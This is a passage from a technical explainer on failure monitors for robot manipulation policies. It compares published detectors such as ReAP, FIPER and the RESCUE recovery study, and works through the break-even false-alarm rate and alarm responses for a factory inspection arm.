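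The proposed action helps the predictor. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with an action from another rollout of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Forecasting further ahead made little difference with $\pi_0$, as balanced accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.84 for forecasts of one to 30 steps. With OpenVLA, the predictor forecast only one step ahead and still caught 17 failures that the detector missed. The predictor's value may therefore come more from checking whether an action suits the scene than from forecasting.

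ReAP's alarms came before the onset of the failures it detected, by an average of 8% of the rollout's length with OpenVLA and 5% with $\pi_0$. In the same test, FIPER's alarms came after the onset, by 49% and 18% of the rollout's length, although its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was higher than ReAP's (0.81 against 0.77). The test used a rival team's version of FIPER, and a language model marked the onsets. OpenVLA also normally gives one fixed action for each observation, so the team had to construct the random samples that FIPER needs.

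On tasks outside its training data, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.68, only slightly higher than the next-best monitor's 0.66. On a real two-armed robot, with 40 test rollouts per task, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates. The system only recorded the alarms, so these tests do not show whether stopping a suspicious action would have prevented a failure.

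### Which signals each cause should change

Several signals together can also help find the cause of a deviation. The table gives the order in which signals should change for each of the inspection arm's four possible causes. These orders come from reasoning about how each signal works, and no experiment measured the complete sequences.

| Cause | First signals | Later signals | Expected timescale |
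|---|---|---|---|
| Haze on the lens | Unfamiliarity of the images and average confidence drift | Share of housings flagged changes, then reports of missed cracks arrive | Weeks |
| New type of part | Unfamiliarity jumps at the first new housing | Action entropy rises and plans change, then retries and cycle time increase | Seconds for the first signals, hours for the results |
| Tampered position sensor | The camera and the joint sensors disagree about the gripper's position | Plans become unstable, near-crossings increase, housings land in the wrong place | Under a second for a sudden change, minutes or longer for a gradual one |
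| Faulty policy update | Confidence, embeddings and plan stability change together at the restart | Cycle time, retries and success rate change | The first few rollouts for the first signals, hours or days for the results |

Signals that stay normal also help identify the cause of a change. A new type of part should leave the residual between the camera and the joint sensors unchanged, and the other signals should return to normal whenever the old parts come back. Haze may make the camera's position estimate noisier, which spreads out the residual but keeps its average near zero, whereas an altered joint sensor shifts the average. A policy update should not affect the motor current in a fixed test movement that runs without the policy.

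Researchers have measured some of the effects in this table on other machines, such as the short delay after a sudden sensor change and the rise in unfamiliarity when an object changes colour. Each experiment followed only one or two signals, so the order of the signals is still an inference.

The order in which signals appear can also vary within the same type of cause. In FIPER's pretzel task, Römer and colleagues rotated the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The rope looked normal in the first images and sprang back only after the robot had put one end on the table. Likewise, a new housing with the usual shape but a heavier casting would look familiar, and the first sign would be extra motor current when the arm lifted it.

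### Why the pattern can't prove an attack

A pattern of signals can point to the position sensor without showing that anyone tampered with it. How much it should change an engineer's suspicion follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid \text{signals})}{P(\text{fault} \mid \text{signals})} = \frac{P(\text{signals} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{signals} \mid \text{fault})} \times \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{fault})}.$$

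Suppose loose sensor mounts are 99 times as common as tampering, and both are equally likely to produce the same 5-millimetre offset. After the alarm, the odds are still 99 to 1 in favour of a loose mount. A thousand more readings of the same offset would make engineers more certain that it exists but would not change these odds.

An attacker can also choose a pattern that resembles ordinary wear, for example by adding a hundredth of a millimetre to a sensor reading every hour. *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), a Robot Report article sponsored by the security company VicOne, points out that the camera, model and controller may all appear to work while an attacker manipulates what the robot perceives.

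Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as login records, a broken seal on the sensor's housing, or a calibration file that no longer matches its signed copy. The monitor can help by showing when the change began. If the offset began two minutes after an unknown account logged in, tampering becomes much more likely than 1 in 100. However, a technician using a new account to repair the sensor would leave the same trace.

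The engineers can act before they know whether a loose mount or an intruder caused a false position reading. The reading is equally dangerous either way, so the arm should stop using the sensor. But they should copy the logs before restarting or recalibrating anything, because a repair can destroy the evidence.

### Whether the robot can still recover

An accurate alarm is useful only if somebody can still do something about the failure. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot and its policy every eight or ten steps. They could return to the same moment repeatedly and try different responses, which is impossible with a real robot. They ran 128,340 continuations from 1,562 original rollouts.

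The two possible responses were to let the policy carry on or to run a fixed recovery script. In the script, the arm paused, released any object it was trying to hold and moved back, and then the policy tried again. The original time limit of 220 steps still applied. The researchers called a saved state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from that state was at least 50%.

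OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, failed in 66 of 481 rollouts on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. If the robot could only carry on, 14 of these failures were recoverable from at least one saved state. If it could also use the recovery script, 34 were. The other 32 could not be recovered by either response from any saved state, so even the earliest alarm would not have made these responses work.

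The chance to recover also tended to disappear early. In the 14 failures that the policy could have recovered from by carrying on, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44. Where the robot later dropped the object, it did so a median of 34 steps after that point, so an alarm triggered by the drop would usually have come too late for the policy to succeed alone. With the script, the last chance to recover came at a median of step 64.

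Recovery can also do harm. In a test with a deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable state if the robot carried on, but only 41 did if it ran the recovery script. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the figure was 25 of 55 with either response. A recovery movement that helps one policy may therefore disrupt another, so an owner needs to test it with the policy that will use it.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

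If an attempt is lost anyway, stopping it early saves time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate whether these savings pay for the false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the robot stops, somebody resets the scene, and a new attempt begins. They measure all costs in resets. The highest false-alarm rate at which this rule costs no more than never stopping early is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C_{\text{never}}}.$$

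Here $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures that the monitor detects, and $c$ the cost of one step. A failed attempt normally lasts $T_f$ steps, but ends at step $t_d$ if the monitor detects the failure. An attempt that would have succeeded after $T_s$ steps ends at step $t_{fa}$ if the monitor interrupts it. $C_{\text{never}}$ is the expected cost of completing a task, including any repeated attempts, if the robot never stops early.

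Suppose the robot fails in 10% of attempts and the monitor detects 80% of failures, on average at step 100 of 220. Successes take 110 steps, false alarms come at step 60, and each step costs 0.005 of a reset. Without a monitor, an attempt costs on average

$$0.005 \times (0.9 \times 110 + 0.1 \times 220) = 0.605$$

resets in running time. One attempt in ten fails, and the robot then needs a reset and has to start again, so

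$$C_{\text{never}} = 0.605 + 0.1\,(1 + C_{\text{never}}), \qquad C_{\text{never}} \approx 0.783.$$

In 1,000 attempts there are 100 failures. The monitor stops 80 of them 120 steps early, which saves 0.6 resets each, or 48 in total. A false alarm costs one reset plus a complete new task at 0.783, less the 0.25 saved by not finishing the interrupted attempt, so about 1.53 in all. The 48 resets pay for about 31 false alarms. With 900 successes, the break-even rate is

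$$f^* = \frac{48}{900 \times 1.533} \approx 3.5\%.$$

At this rate, 80 of 111 alarms (72%) would be correct. About 5% of FIPER's alarms on the inspection arm would be correct. If a step counted as 0.001 of a reset, close to the value in the paper's tests, the limit would fall to 0.9%, because stopping a failure early would save less.

In the two main simulated tests, acting on alarms would be worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0 to 3.3%, even with a detector that identified every failure at the first step. This break-even rate is lower for a real monitor. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, it caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, so its break-even rate was 1.0%. The researchers had set its threshold for 5% false alarms, and the actual rate was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added the equivalent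 of 0.08 resets per completed task.

None of the monitors clearly lowered costs in these two tests. A version of the SAFE probe had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%, against a target of 5%, and added 0.50 resets per completed task. A timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 added only 0.004. When the researchers instead chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never triggered an alarm in the final test.

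Monitors were more useful when failures were common. In one test with a weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts, the SAFE-style monitor reduced resets by 0.04 per completed task. A recently deployed robot that often fails may therefore benefit from automatic stops that would hinder it once it has improved. A lasting deviation that raises the failure rate can also make the same alarms worth acting on.

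### When a failure does physical harm

Every failure in these experiments was a timeout, and the calculation does not include damage. Suppose that each failure causes damage equivalent to $D$ resets and that a correct alarm always prevents it. The saving from each correct alarm becomes $c\,(T_f - t_d) + D$. $C_{\text{never}}$ also rises, because a robot that never stops early incurs all the damage. The table applies this to the example.

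| Damage per failure, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 100 | 71% |

A monitor useless on a robot that sorts plastic cups could therefore be well worth having on one that handles glass or works beside people. But the alarm has to come before the damage. If only half of the correct alarms come in time, the limit for $D = 10$ falls from 36% to 19%.

As the damage grows, the limit approaches but never exceeds 80%, the share of failures that the monitor detects. A monitor that also stopped 80% of successes would not help tell failures from successes. The robot would need five times as many attempts to complete each task, with the same number of damaging failures per completed task as without a monitor. When the possible harm is severe, an owner also shouldn't rely on an average. A hard limit on speed or force is appropriate even if it causes more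 resets than it prevents.

### Matching the response to the alarm

Stopping and resetting is expensive, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable if the response is cheaper. Let $q$ be the probability that an alarm is correct, $B$ the benefit of responding to a correct alarm, and $K$ the cost of responding to a false one. The response is worthwhile if

$$qB > (1-q)K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{K}{B+K}.$$

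In the earlier example, $B$ is 0.6 and $K$ is 1.53, which gives the 72% above. If slowing down caused a loss of 0.05 resets and, when the alarm was right, prevented a loss of 0.3 resets, $q$ would need to be only 14%.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that when the same alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, depending on the monitor and test. In the two main tests, however, it was still not clearly lower than the cost of ignoring the alarms. They did not test slowing down or asking a person, so the following comparison rests on reasoning rather than test results.

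| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Where it suits the inspection arm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Almost none | Haze, wear and other changes over days or weeks |
| Slow down | Seconds | An unfamiliar housing or brief uncertainty about the grasp |
| Ask a person | Minutes of attention and waiting | Repeated failed grasps, or a new part that the policy can't handle |
| Stop | A reset and a new attempt | A large sensor disagreement or a movement towards a forbidden zone |

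Logging warning signs doesn't stop a failure in progress, but it lets engineers count them. A single unfamiliar image means little, but 200 in a day, when the usual number is 20, would justify cleaning the lens.

Slowing the arm lets the policy take more observations over the same distance and reduces the force of any collision. At the alarm rates calculated for FIPER, about 217 rollouts an hour would trigger a slowdown. If each took a second longer, the arm would lose about three and a half minutes an hour, or 6% of its output. Slower movement could also differ from the policy's training data, which came from demonstrations at normal speed. The engineers should test the slowdown before relying on it and recalibrate the monitor with it active.

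A person can resolve cases that the policy can't, but not at 217 alarms an hour. A request would arrive every 17 seconds, and the operator would probably start approving requests without looking. Asking a person also takes longer than most lead times. If the arm will drop a housing in six seconds and the operator needs 30 to answer, the arm has to pause in a safe position while it waits.

Only an automatic stop is fast enough for a sudden fault near a person or a forbidden zone. A signal with a clear physical meaning, such as a crossed limit or a large residual, should trigger it, because an uncertain score would stop the line too often. The engineers also have to decide how the robot should stop in each phase of the task. An arm that cuts power to its gripper may drop the housing, so it may be safer to hold still.

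The two rules for combining signals can trigger different responses on the same robot. The monitor logs the rollout if either signal is high. If both are high, the arm slows down, and if they stay high for several plans, it pauses and requests help. ReAP's predictor would fit between these steps because it scores a chunk before the arm moves. If the predicted risk is high, the policy could generate another chunk in a fraction of a second, though Liu and colleagues did not test this.

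Every response to an alarm except logging it makes the false-alarm rate harder to measure, because if the arm stops, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. A simulator can return to the same moment and let the policy continue, but in a factory the owner has to let some flagged rollouts continue. If a failure would at worst put a housing in the wrong tray, the arm could ignore one in ten of those alarms at random, and somebody could check where the housings ended up.
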